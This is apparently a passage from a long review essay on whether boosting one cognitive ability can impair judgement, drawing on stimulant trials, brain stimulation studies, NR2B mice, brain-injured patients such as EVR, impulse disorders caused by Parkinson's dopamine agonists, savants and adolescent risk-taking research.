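Stimulants can make sleep-deprived people more alert without improving their decisions. In *Gambling when sleep deprived* (2012), 54 people played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which they draw cards from several decks and must learn to avoid those that pay large prizes but lose money over time. They chose well when rested and badly after 23 hours awake. After 44 hours, each took caffeine, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo. All three stimulants reduced sleepiness and sped up reactions, but none improved choices compared with placebo. Participants' choices did improve after a night's sleep.

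The stimulants did help with some other complex tasks, so they did more than restore alertness. In *Sustaining executive functions during sleep deprivation*, Killgore, Kahn-Greene and colleagues (2009) found that people on modafinil or dextroamphetamine solved a planning puzzle in fewer moves than those on placebo. People on modafinil were also better at abandoning a rule once it stopped working. The groups had only 12 to 16 people each, so a partial benefit in the gambling task could have gone unnoticed.

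Dextroamphetamine also restored sleep-deprived people's willingness to take risks. In *Restoration of Risk-Propensity During Sleep Deprivation* (Killgore, Grugle and colleagues, 2008), volunteers played a game in which each pump of a balloon earned money until the balloon burst. Sleep loss made people on placebo 32 per cent more cautious than they had been when rested, while those on dextroamphetamine took about as many risks as usual. The numbers of people and the doses match those of the gambling experiment, so the volunteers were probably the same.

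Together, these results suggest an example of errors that cancel. Taking fewer risks may protect a tired person who is bad at telling good risks from bad ones. A drug that restored the appetite for risk but not the ability to choose would remove that protection. This is the danger described in the second-best argument, although the researchers did not test whether caution had been protecting anyone.

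### Small average benefits

Healthy, rested people gain little from these drugs on average. Kredlow, Keshishian and colleagues (2019) combined 19 placebo-controlled trials of single doses of modafinil in this group and found only a small benefit. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis of methylphenidate that found some improvement in memory but no significant improvement in attention or executive function, the abilities used to plan and control behaviour. By contrast, *Pills or Push-Ups?* describes a review of 31 modafinil trials that found consistent gains in attention but no significant change in memory. The paper adds that modafinil may impair creative and flexible thinking.

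An average effect close to zero could hide gains for some people and losses for others. *Pills or Push-Ups?* reports that methylphenidate and modafinil both seem to help low performers more than high performers. One likely reason is that these drugs raise dopamine, a neurotransmitter that works best at medium levels. According to *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, people with too little dopamine can struggle with focus and motivation, while too much can lead to impulsive behaviour, paranoid thoughts and weaker control over thinking. Dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease can help one mental function and impair another in the same patient.

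Chance alone can produce this pattern, as it can in the knapsack experiment. Suppose two people would each score 100 on average, but on the first day one happens to score 90 and the other 110. If both score 100 the next day after taking a drug that does nothing, the drug will seem to have helped the person who scored 90 and harmed the one who scored 110. To rule this out, researchers must compare the changes with those of similar people on placebo, or group people by something other than the score they hope to improve.

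If the drugs' effects do depend on a person's baseline, this limits these drugs more than it limits enhancement in general. Someone whose dopamine is already near the best level cannot become much cleverer by raising it, but a genetic change or a larger brain might work in some other way.

### New symbols for numbers

The best-known evidence that raising one mental ability can lower another comes from an experiment with weak electrical currents. In 2013 Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh trained 19 volunteers for six days on a new set of symbols for numbers. A cylinder might stand for five and a triangle for nine, as Gizmodo's *Boosting Brain Power Comes At A Price* explains. The volunteers saw two symbols at a time and pressed a key for the one they thought stood for the larger number. At first they could only guess, but they gradually learned the order from feedback.

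During training, one group received stimulation over the posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the head that helps process numbers. Another received it over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that contributes to learning and working memory. The remaining volunteers received sham stimulation.

The researchers also tested whether people had come to use the symbols automatically. With ordinary digits, someone who sees a large 5 beside a small 9 takes slightly longer to say that the 5 is printed larger, because they can't help noticing that 9 is the bigger number. A longer delay means their knowledge of the numbers is more automatic.

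| Area stimulated | Learning the symbols | Using them automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Parietal | Faster than with sham | Less automatic |
| Prefrontal | Slower than with sham | More automatic |

The opposite results make it unlikely that the current simply made people more alert or distracted them, because either effect should have changed both groups in the same direction. Colzato and colleagues cite the experiment to support their view that a gain in one function comes with a loss in another. Brem, Fried and colleagues (2014), in *Is neuroenhancement by noninvasive brain stimulation a net zero-sum proposition?*, consider that view helpful only if researchers define its limits tightly.

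However, each group had only about six people, so one or two unusual learners could have changed the result. The harm was also narrow. Lazzaro, Fucà and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition* that the gain in automatic use applied only to the symbols people had practised. Less automatic use may not always be a loss, because a person who can ignore what a symbol means will be quicker to judge its size. Gizmodo quotes Cohen Kadosh saying that people in the parietal group "had trouble accessing what they'd learned", which would be a clearer disadvantage.

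An earlier experiment is consistent with the parietal half of the result. Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues (2010), in *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence*, used the same kind of training and found that parietal stimulation could improve or impair automatic use, depending on the direction of the current. The improvement lasted at least six months. This suggests that the outcome depends on details of the method, and that a different arrangement of electrodes might avoid the loss.

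Lazzaro and colleagues review two other studies of number processing that compared parietal with prefrontal stimulation, but neither trained people on new symbols, so neither repeated the 2013 experiment. Of the 26 studies of number skills and arithmetic in their review, 20 reported an improvement, but the methods varied too much for a meta-analysis. That count is also too optimistic if researchers are less likely to publish failures, and few of the studies looked for losses in other abilities.

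Some of the experiments that looked for a trade-off between mental abilities found none. In *Long-Term Enhancement of Brain Function and Cognition Using Cognitive Training*, prefrontal stimulation with a randomly varying current made people learn arithmetic faster without changing their performance on tests of attention or mental rotation. Cohen Kadosh told MIT Technology Review that his team had not seen the same trade-off in some other tasks. Eric Wassermann, a neurologist, pointed out in the same article that boosting one mental system may burden another, whatever the method. If so, the trade-off might come from learning in a certain way, and ordinary teaching could produce it too.

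### A calculating champion and six mathematicians

Krause, Dresler and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition*, tested prefrontal stimulation on G.M., a world champion in mental calculation. He received numbers of 100 or 120 digits, each the product of 20 six-digit primes, and had to find one of those primes. Stimulation made no significant difference to his speed. His accuracy was almost 11 per cent lower than with sham stimulation, but this difference could have been due to chance. He completed six usable sessions in two days, and a further session ended early because he could no longer concentrate, so fatigue may have obscured any effect.

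Since no comparable participants could attempt G.M.'s problems, the researchers gave six postgraduates in mathematical subjects ordinary multiplications, such as 669 × 86. Their accuracy was 68 per cent with sham stimulation and 38 per cent with real stimulation (P = 0.046), while their speed hardly changed. Krause and colleagues suggest that further excitation has little effect on brains already working near their best level, or impairs them. They cite a similar experiment in which stimulation worsened expert pianists' finger control.

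That explanation goes beyond what the experiment can support. The experiment didn't test people who were worse at calculation on the same task, so the current might have impaired anyone who received it. The current also covered a different range of frequencies from the one that had helped university students learn arithmetic in earlier experiments. A drop of 31 percentage points is surprisingly large for such a weak current, and only six people took part, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone bases a theory on it.

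### Who benefits from stimulation

A larger experiment better addresses the question of baseline ability. In *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation*, Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 72 young adults, 24 per group, to prefrontal, parietal or sham stimulation. The participants practised two kinds of arithmetic for five days, learning either to apply a method or to memorise answers.

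Prefrontal stimulation made people faster at applying the method (P = 0.008), but not at recalling memorised answers. Early in training the gain was roughly half a second, on typical times of about three seconds, and it seemed to shrink on later days. Parietal stimulation had no reliable effect. In the 2013 experiment, by contrast, prefrontal stimulation had slowed learning. The two experiments used different currents and tasks, so their results do not contradict each other, but together they make it hard to argue that stimulating a given area always has the same drawback.

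The researchers scanned people's brains beforehand to measure how closely prefrontal and parietal activity rose and fell together. In the sham group, people with weaker connections between these areas learned the method less well. With prefrontal stimulation, people with equally weak connections did as well as those with strong ones, or better. Regression to the mean is a much less likely explanation here than in the knapsack experiment, because the researchers divided people by a brain scan and compared them with a sham group.

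Cohen Kadosh (2025), in *Zapping the brain's prefrontal cortex with electricity helps people learn math*, says that the technique does not make the best learners better, and presents it as a way to narrow gaps between students. Stimulation seemed to impair learning in participants whose levels of GABA, a chemical that dampens brain activity, fell during the experiment and whose brain connections had grown stronger. That finding depends on an interaction between four factors in groups of 24, so it is much less secure than the average benefit.

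### Mice with better memories

Genetic changes in mice come closer to permanent enhancement. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues gave mice extra NR2B, part of a receptor that helps strengthen connections between brain cells that are active at the same time. More NR2B keeps the receptor open for longer, so the animal can link events slightly further apart in time. These are the "Doogie" mice that Bostrom and colleagues mention.

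The mice remembered a familiar object after three days, when ordinary mice had forgotten it, but not after a week. They found a hidden platform in a pool of water more quickly and learned a stronger fear of a place where they had received a shock. They also lost that fear faster once the shocks stopped. If they had only become better at retaining memories, they should have kept the fear longer, so in this respect the gain in learning was well balanced.

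In 2001 Feng Wei and colleagues reported that the mice were more sensitive to pain. The mice reacted normally to brief heat, but more strongly and for longer to lasting pain from inflammation. Tang and two colleagues replied that the mice might just be better at learning from pain, rather than feeling more of it. The same receptor affects both memory and pain, so a change that strengthens one can strengthen the other. If Wei's interpretation is right, this would explain the extra pain, and the gain in memory did not use up a resource that had kept pain in check.

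### From small gains to large ones

None of these trials in people raised an ability far beyond its normal range, and their results are compatible with very different predictions about what would happen if one did. Suppose a drug raises reasoning by 0.2 standard deviations and worsens calibration by 0.001. If the loss grows in proportion to the gain, then a gain of seven standard deviations, the level that Benson-Tilsen hopes for, would worsen calibration by 0.035, which hardly matters. If the loss grows with the square of the gain, as net losses do near an evolutionary optimum, it would worsen calibration by about 1.2, which would be disastrous. To have a good chance of detecting the loss of 0.001, a trial would need about 16 million people in each group.

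Researchers can't solve this problem by raising the dose, because the drugs stop helping long before anyone gains seven standard deviations. Harm from a very high dose would also be better evidence about the drug than about intelligence, since too much dopamine may make a person impulsive without making them much cleverer.

Short trials can make lasting changes look worse or better than they would be. People tested 90 minutes after taking a pill have had no time to get used to it, so they may do worse than they would after a month of practice. But they have also had no time to build habits around the drug, take on work that depends on it or change what they care about. Even a delay of hours can matter. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, people tended to think it safer to fly a plane on modafinil than on placebo, but felt sleepier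 later on.

A well-replicated loss would be more informative than a failure to find one, because it would show that one ability can improve in a human brain while another gets worse. For judgement, the closest finding so far is modafinil's effect on confidence in very tired people. It gives researchers who test stronger enhancements a reason to always ask people how well they think they are doing and compare the answers with their scores.

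## Case studies of patients and of people with exceptional abilities

Drugs and brain stimulation change healthy people only slightly, but an injury or illness can drastically alter one part of a mind and leave the rest almost intact. Some patients have remained very intelligent but lost the ability to run their own lives.

### Intelligent patients who could not manage their lives

The best known of these patients is an accountant called EVR. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* describes him as happily married, a father of two and a leader in his community, and Schneider and Koenigs (2017) add that he had always been prudent and responsible. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low behind the forehead and close to the midline.

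Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published the case of EVR in 1985. His IQ was over 130, higher than about 98 per cent of people's, and *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* notes that he also scored highly on tests of executive function. Yet he drifted through several jobs, went into business with a man with a questionable reputation and went bankrupt. He divorced twice in two years. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more, according to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*.

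EVR still knew how sensible people behave. When Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him social problems to discuss in 1991, he suggested solutions and foresaw their consequences as well as healthy people did. Damasio later recalled that EVR, after listing a series of options, said he still wouldn't know what to do.

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess describe a similar gap in three people with head injuries. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a range of tests meant to detect frontal damage. Shallice and Burgess gave them several fairly simple tasks to fit into 15 to 30 minutes. In one version, they had to run errands in a London shopping street, such as buying a brown loaf and finding out what they needed to know to send a postcard, while spending as little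 as possible. All three had severe difficulties, typically because they persisted with one task for too long.

An intelligence test does not reveal this problem because the examiner decides what the question is, when to start and when to move on. Outside the clinic, people have to decide these things themselves. Someone whose IQ rose by 30 points might therefore become much better at solving set problems but no better at deciding which problems are worth their time.

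EVR's case is strong evidence that high intelligence does not guarantee good judgement. It is much weaker evidence that raising intelligence does harm, because his operation impaired him without enhancing any ability. Doctors are also more likely to write up a patient whose life has fallen apart than one who went back to work. The famous case of Phineas Gage is less clear than it sounds. Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the skull in 1848, supposedly became irresponsible with his intelligence intact. But nobody gave him an intelligence test, and he later spent years driving stagecoaches in Chile, a job that is hard to do without some reliability.

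### Somatic markers and the Iowa gambling task

Damasio proposed that EVR had lost the emotional signals that normally guide choices. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, a bad outcome produces a reaction in the body, such as a racing heart or a sinking stomach, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex links that reaction to the kind of choice that led to it. When a similar choice comes up, part of the reaction returns, and the option feels wrong before the person has worked out why. This rules out most options and leaves only a few to think about. Without these signals, a person choosing a restaurant would have to compare every one on its merits.

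Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task in 1994 to study such patients. It is the same card game that sleep-deprived volunteers later played badly. Two of its four decks pay $100 a card, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in penalties, for a net loss of $250. The other two decks pay $50 a card and bring $250 in penalties every ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Over 100 cards, healthy people gradually move to the decks with smaller prizes, while patients with ventromedial damage keep choosing the ones that lose money.

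In 1997 the same group measured how much people's skin sweated as they played. Healthy players began to avoid the bad decks, and to sweat slightly when about to choose from one, before they could explain what was wrong with those decks. The patients did not sweat in anticipation. Some eventually worked out which decks were bad and still chose from them, much as EVR could describe a sensible plan and then not follow it.

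Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this interpretation in 2004. The original researchers had asked players only broad questions, such as what they knew about the game. Maia and McClelland asked detailed questions about each deck and found that players who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choices. The players' sweating might therefore result from conscious knowledge, so the task does not show that bodily signals guide people before they understand the game.

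They also suggested another reason for the patients' failure. The bad decks pay well at first and bring heavy losses only later, so players have to give up a preference they have just learned. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by rearranging the cards so that the losses came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. The patients may do badly in the original game mainly because they are slow to abandon a choice that has begun to lose money, regardless of their bodily responses.

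Ventromedial damage can even improve some decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* compared 33 healthy people with 16 patients who had medial prefrontal damage on one side of the brain and one man, MJ, who had it on both. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win and bet on the outcome. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, although it was irrelevant. The patients did this less, and MJ bet unusually well. But MJ had developed personality disturbances after the brain haemorrhage that caused his damage, so his better betting did not mean that his life was going well. One possible reason, based on the second-best argument, is that a bias that loses money in an artificial game may be useful elsewhere.

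### A drug that restores movement and weakens self-control

Treatment for Parkinson's disease is a closer match to unbalanced enhancement, because the drugs do improve some abilities. Weintraub and Mamikonyan (2019), in *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*, describe "Ms. A", a conscientious woman diagnosed at 51. Her neurologist prescribed pramipexole, a dopamine agonist (a drug that directly stimulates the brain's dopamine receptors), and her movement improved. Four to six months later, she noticed that her occasional trips to the casino, for which she allowed herself $40, were becoming longer, more frequent and more expensive.

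Over the next two years her dose rose fourfold, and she gambled away $1 million and gained 40 pounds. She understood that she was doing harm but could not stop. When she came off the drug, the urges disappeared within two weeks, but similar problems returned when she briefly tried a different agonist. By then she had lost the family business and gone bankrupt. Her movement symptoms have been harder to treat since.

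The overdose hypothesis explains how the same dose could both help and harm her. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that supply dopamine to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The upper (dorsal) striatum, which contributes to movement and to switching between tasks, loses the most dopamine. The lower (ventral) striatum, which contributes to learning from rewards, loses less, though *Frontostriatal Cognitive Staging in Parkinson's Disease* puts even this loss at about 60 per cent.

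Suppose dopamine activity has fallen to 10 per cent of normal in the dorsal striatum and 40 per cent in the ventral striatum. Apart from the 40, the numbers in this example are invented. A dose that adds 80 percentage points in both parts brings the dorsal part to 90, almost normal, but pushes the ventral part to 120, so no single dose can suit both. If each part works best at a medium level, the dose that restores movement can impair learning about rewards.

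The excess may also make learning one-sided. An unexpected reward causes a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the tendency to repeat the action that led to the reward. A disappointment causes a dip in dopamine, which strengthens the tendency to avoid the action that led to the disappointment. *Unlucky punches* (Theis, Probst and colleagues, 2021) explains that an agonist keeps stimulating the receptors during the dip, which masks it. A gambler taking the drug would then learn at least as much as usual from wins but too little from losses.

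Experiments that compare the same patients on and off their medication support the hypothesis. *Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease* describes work by Roshan Cools and colleagues in which patients were better at switching tasks on their usual drugs than off them, but worse at reversal learning, which means changing a choice once a different option starts to be rewarded. Maia and McClelland thought the Iowa gambling task required reversal learning. In another of these experiments, patients taking levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, bet more impulsively than they did without it.

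*Dopamine-Related Reduction of Semantic Spreading Activation in Patients With Parkinson's Disease* reports a brain-imaging experiment that found both effects in the same people. Medication increased activity in the dorsal striatum, and patients switched tasks better. It also increased the ventral striatum's response to rewards, and this went with poorer anticipation of rewards. The drug moved the dorsal striatum into its working range and the ventral striatum out of it, and nothing here suggests that task switching took a resource away from reward learning.

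### How many patients develop a compulsion

In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues carried out the largest survey, covering 3,090 treated patients in the United States and Canada. Of these, 13.6 per cent had at least one of four disorders: compulsive gambling, buying, eating and sexual behaviour. The rate was 17.1 per cent among patients taking an agonist and 6.9 per cent among the rest.

A survey taken at one time misses people who have recovered or have yet to fall ill. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, followed 411 patients for up to five years. They estimated that 46.1 per cent of those without an impulse control disorder at the start would develop one within five years (95 per cent confidence interval 37.4 to 55.7). The estimate was 51.5 per cent for people who had ever taken a dopamine agonist and 12.4 per cent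 for those who never had. Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with a higher risk.

Later studies report widely different overall rates of impulse control disorders. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* found them in 12.7 per cent of 613 Spanish patients and 1.6 per cent of people without the disease. *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* reports that 26.5 to 29.3 per cent of patients had one at any given time during a two-year study. Three papers give separate figures for each behaviour: *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study* (a European survey), *Uric Acid and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (a Polish sample) and *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* (a Brazilian sample).

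| Patients | Any problem | Gambling | Buying | Eating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada (3,090) | 13.6% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.3% |
| Europe (survey) | about 45% | 4.2% | 15.1% | 23.2% |
| Poland (172) | 24.4% | 4.7% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| Southern Brazil (90) | 46.7% | 1.1% | 15.6% | 23.3% |

Some of this variation comes from differences in what researchers count. The European total includes excessive hobbies and overuse of medication, and the Brazilian figures come from a screening questionnaire, which may pick up mild cases. The rate of gambling varies much less and never exceeds 5 per cent, perhaps because gambling is easier to distinguish from ordinary behaviour than a large appetite is.

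The disease alone does not seem to cause these problems. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* compared 168 untreated patients with 143 healthy people. Gambling problems affected 1.2 per cent of the patients and 0.7 per cent of the healthy people. Eating problems were, if anything, rarer among the patients (7.1 against 10.5 per cent).

The large surveys did not randomly assign patients to take agonists, so some of the difference between users and non-users may have other causes. For example, doctors often prefer agonists for younger patients, who are at higher risk anyway. But the link with dose and the recovery of patients who stop make it very likely that the drugs cause much of the harm. Theis and colleagues add that people taking similar drugs for other conditions, such as fibromyalgia, have developed the same compulsions.

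### Why most patients escape

The overdose hypothesis doesn't easily explain why many patients on the same drugs never develop a compulsion. Theis and colleagues argue that some people are vulnerable before they start treatment. They cite a study that scanned 31 untreated patients, 11 of whom developed symptoms over about the next 32 months. Those 11 had started with fewer dopamine transporters, the proteins that clear dopamine after its release, in the ventral striatum. On this account, their reward system had adjusted to a weak supply of dopamine, so an ordinary dose was too much for it.

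Other findings suggest that the simple version of the hypothesis is incomplete. *Linking brain activity during sequential gambling to impulse control in Parkinson's disease* found weaker activity in brain areas that restrain behaviour in affected patients, whether or not they had taken their medication. This weaker activity could predate treatment or be a lasting effect of it. *Dopamine agonist treatment increases sensitivity to gamble outcomes in the hippocampus* found that only some reward areas became more responsive when newly diagnosed patients started an agonist. The effect was strongest at low doses, whereas a simple overdose should have had more effect at high doses.

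If vulnerability matters this much, a trial of an enhancement could find no average loss of self-control even though the treatment severely harmed a few people. Researchers might also miss the harm by choosing the wrong test. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) reports that general cognitive tests often fail to distinguish affected patients from unaffected ones. Patients with an active compulsion are frequently faster than healthy people at stopping a movement they have begun, which many laboratories treat as a sign of good self-control. Most studies of patience, however, find that these patients prefer a small reward now to a larger one later.

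Asking the patients may not help either, because many do not regard their behaviour as a problem or are too ashamed to report it. Relatives often give a different account. Some patients start giving away so much money that they endanger their finances. Both the patient and an observer might take this for a new and more generous set of values. If the giving stops when the dose is reduced, there is good reason to doubt that interpretation.

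### What happens when patients stop the drug

Compulsions usually fade after patients stop taking an agonist, but not always as quickly as Ms. A's did. *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* (Witt, Levin and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which 80 per cent of patients recovered after reducing the dose and all of them after stopping. But in the cohort that Corvol and colleagues followed, about half of those who stopped still had symptoms after one year, and 30 per cent after two. No randomised trial has tested stopping the drug or reducing the dose. Some patients can't stop, because their movement deteriorates or they suffer withdrawal, with panic attacks, depression and cravings for the drug.

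Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues, in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, found that 53.8 per cent of 78 patients who began with a compulsion still had one after an average of 4.4 years. This is little evidence of how long the harm outlasts the drug, because doctors had decided to withdraw the agonist in only 19.2 per cent of cases. Cognitive decline was less common among these patients (19.2 per cent) than among those who began without a compulsion (37.1 per cent).

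The risk grows over years of treatment, unlike the trouble with new glasses. This may be because the patient learns slightly too much from each win and slightly too little from each loss. A trial of a few weeks would miss most of this harm.

Even so, the drugs are an imperfect model of enhancement, because they bring movement and task switching back towards normal, not beyond it, in brains that are already diseased. *Pramipexole Impairs Stimulus-Response Learning in Healthy Young Adults* tested whether the disease is necessary for the harm by giving the drug to healthy people, and it impaired their learning too. The overdose hypothesis also implies that the compulsions result from the drug's lack of precision, so a treatment that raised dopamine only in the dorsal striatum should help patients without causing them. These cases are therefore better evidence that imprecise methods are risky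 than that greater mental ability is.

### Extraordinary memory

Patients who lose judgement have usually not gained an exceptional ability, so it is also useful to study people who have one. When such a person also has a serious difficulty, the ability may have caused the difficulty, the difficulty may have caused the ability, or something else may have caused both.

The psychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevskii, a Moscow newspaper reporter, for almost thirty years from the 1920s. Shereshevskii could repeat long lists of words years after hearing them once. He had strong synaesthesia, so he experienced sounds with colours, textures and tastes. He remembered a list by imagining its items along a familiar street. His rare mistakes often happened because he had imagined an item where it was hard to see. He once left out an egg because he had placed it against a white wall.

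The same images made reading difficult for him. Each word called up its own picture, and the pictures crowded out the meaning of the sentence, especially if it was a metaphor. He also had trouble with faces because their expressions kept changing. Imagery too vivid to ignore seems to have caused both the gift and the difficulty.

Shereshevskii may also have relied on memory in place of reasoning. Luria gave him a table of numbers in which each row followed an obvious pattern (1234, 2345, 3456), and he memorised it item by item without noticing the pattern. Yudkowsky warned of this over-reliance on a strong ability. Shereshevskii also drifted between jobs before he became a stage performer, but we cannot tell from one case whether his memory was the cause.

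People with highly superior autobiographical memory can say what they did on almost any date since childhood. Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described the first case in 2006, a woman who called her remembering "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting" and who did poorly on some tests of executive function. In 2012, Aurora LePort and colleagues examined 11 such people, who did no better than others on most standard memory tests but reported more obsessive tendencies.

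In this group, being unable to stop going over past days may help to produce the exceptional memory, because it gives people far more practice at remembering those days. A later study by LePort and colleagues fits this explanation, because these people recalled about as much as anyone else after a week and did better only over longer periods. But remembering every day might equally make a person preoccupied with the past, and tests of adults cannot show which came first.

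People with highly superior autobiographical memory can still form false memories. In 2013 Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tried standard methods of planting false memories on 20 people with this ability and 38 without it, and the two groups were about equally easy to mislead. Someone who is nearly always right about dates has good reason to trust their memory, and could easily trust it too much when it has been distorted in this way.

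### Savants

Savants combine an outstanding skill, often in music, drawing or calendar calculation, with a serious disability, and many are autistic. The psychologist Lorna Selfe described a girl called Nadia who drew horses in convincing perspective at the age of three but could barely speak. Nadia's drawing declined as her language improved, and the two abilities may have competed for a shared resource. She also lost her mother and started at a new school in those years, which could also have contributed to the decline. The artist Stephen Wiltshire, who was mute as a young child, learned to speak without losing his exceptional drawing skill.

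Dementia patients provide better evidence that losing some abilities can bring out others. Bruce Miller and colleagues reported in 2000 that 12 of 69 patients with frontotemporal dementia, which attacks the front and sides of the brain, had gained or kept musical or visual abilities as the disease advanced. One explanation is that the damaged areas normally inhibit other areas. Another is that the disease makes people repeat an activity compulsively, so they paint for hours a day and improve. In either case, the damage came before the skill, so these patients are poor evidence that gaining a skill would cause damage.

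Coincidence can also produce striking cases. Suppose that in a country of 60 million people, one person in 1,000 has an astonishing memory, one in 20 cannot hold down a job, and the two are unrelated. About 3,000 people will have both. They make much better subjects for a book than the 57,000 people with astonishing memories who can hold down a job.

Following ordinary people while they acquire an exceptional skill avoids this problem. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon followed one student of average intelligence, whose memory span rose from 7 digits to 79 over about 230 hours of practice. His span for letters stayed at about six, so the gain was very narrow, but they reported no loss of other abilities.

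In a 2011 study, Katherine Woollett and Eleanor Maguire followed trainee London taxi drivers as they learned the city's 25,000 or so streets. In those who qualified, the back of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, had grown. These drivers also did slightly worse than people who had never trained at redrawing a complicated figure from memory. That task uses another kind of spatial memory, close to the skill they had improved, and the study did not include tests of judgement.

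## Adolescents, gifted children and rising test scores

Some mental abilities mature years before others, so adolescence is a natural case of unbalanced growth that everyone goes through. Bodies, schools and friendships also change in those years, so any change in judgement may have other causes.

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Their measure of cognitive capacity combined a working memory score with the number of digits people could repeat backwards and the number of words they could produce in a minute. It rose steeply until about age 16 and then changed little. Their measure of psychosocial maturity, meaning restraint in tempting or exciting situations, combined resistance to pressure from friends, willingness to wait for a larger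 reward, how well people learned to avoid the bad decks in a version of the Iowa gambling task, and how long they paused before starting a planning puzzle. It was still rising after 18. The researchers call this difference in timing a "maturity gap".

The gap holds only on average. Age accounted for only 9 per cent of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so many 16-year-olds were more restrained than many 25-year-olds. Icenogle and colleagues also found large differences between countries. Psychosocial maturity had no clear relation to age in Jordan or Kenya, and in Colombia it declined after the mid-20s. According to Icenogle's dissertation, *Coming of Age* (2018), psychosocial maturity in some countries reached adult levels no later than cognitive capacity did.

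Measures of self-regulation agree so poorly with one another that four different measures might have shown maturity at a different age. The cognitive tests were also simple. A 16-year-old may match an adult at repeating digits backwards but know far less about how loans work or how jealous people behave.

### Why teenagers take risks

The best-known explanation of teenage recklessness is the dual-systems model, which Strang, Chein and Steinberg (2013) defend in *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking*. One brain system, mainly in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, responds to rewards. Another, which includes the outer parts of the prefrontal cortex, controls impulses. *The Dual Systems Model*, a review of the evidence, reports that sensitivity to rewards peaks in the late teens, while control improves gradually into the early 20s. For some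 years, then, teenagers are more strongly attracted to rewards than adults are and less able to resist them.

In this model, the appetite for rewards outgrows self-control. This does not imply that cleverer teenagers are more reckless. To find out whether they are, researchers have to compare teenagers of the same age who differ in ability.

Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite (2017), in *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking*, review such comparisons and distinguish three tendencies that people often treat as one. Sensation seeking, the attraction to new and exciting experiences, peaks at about 16 in American girls and 19 in boys, and is stronger in teenagers with better working memory. Acting without thinking also peaks in adolescence, but is more common in those with worse working memory. Choosing a small reward now over a larger one later is also more common in those with worse working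 memory, and declines from childhood onwards. In a group of young people in Philadelphia, sensation seekers tried drugs but did not usually go on to use them regularly. Those whose drug use kept increasing at 13 to 15 were much more likely to be impulsive.

These findings partly answer the question, raised by a commenter on the reply to Millidge, of whether clever adolescents change more strangely than others. Better working memory was associated with more experimenting but also with more restraint, so raising it before the rest of the mind matures might do some good. But the findings are only correlations, and working memory is only one part of intelligence.

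The dual-systems model also implies that most teenagers go through a period of imbalance. Meeus, Vollebergh and colleagues (2021), in *On Imbalance of Impulse Control and Sensation Seeking and Adolescent Risk*, tested this with surveys of 7,558 Americans between the ages of 12 and 25. About 31 per cent reported more sensation seeking than impulse control throughout, and this group had the highest levels of tobacco, marijuana and alcohol use. But no group followed the predicted course, in which impulse control falls behind sensation seeking in the middle teens and later catches up or overtakes it.

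That comparison depends on two three-item questionnaires, one with statements such as "I enjoy taking risks" and the other about planning and staying out of trouble. The two traits have no common unit, so someone who scores 3.0 on the first and 2.2 on the second doesn't necessarily have more of the first trait. A safer conclusion is that people who score high on the first and low on the second use more drugs, which could be true at any age.

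Murray, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency*, followed 1,522 young people in Zurich from age 11 to 20. Only 7.4 per cent combined a large imbalance with a peak in delinquency, and the researchers found no such group among the girls. On average, participants reported less self-control at 15 than at 11 (5.26 against 6.05 on a scale from 2 to 8), and had only partly recovered by 20. If this is right, self-control fell while cognitive ability was rising, rather than just improving more slowly. The Americans, however, reported steadily increasing control. The Zurich result is also based on answers to two questions, and 11-year-olds may say they seldom act on impulse because they have met few temptations.

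Risk taking depends partly on opportunity, which complicates comparisons between ages. According to the dual-systems model, risky behaviour should peak in the middle teens, when the imbalance is greatest. Romer and colleagues note that in the United States, smoking and marijuana use peak at around 20, and gonorrhoea and chlamydia between 20 and 24. *The Dual Systems Model* attributes these later peaks to greater opportunity. This is plausible, since a 15-year-old can't legally buy alcohol and parents supervise older teenagers less. But greater opportunity could also explain much of the increase in risk taking between childhood and adolescence, without any imbalance in the brain.

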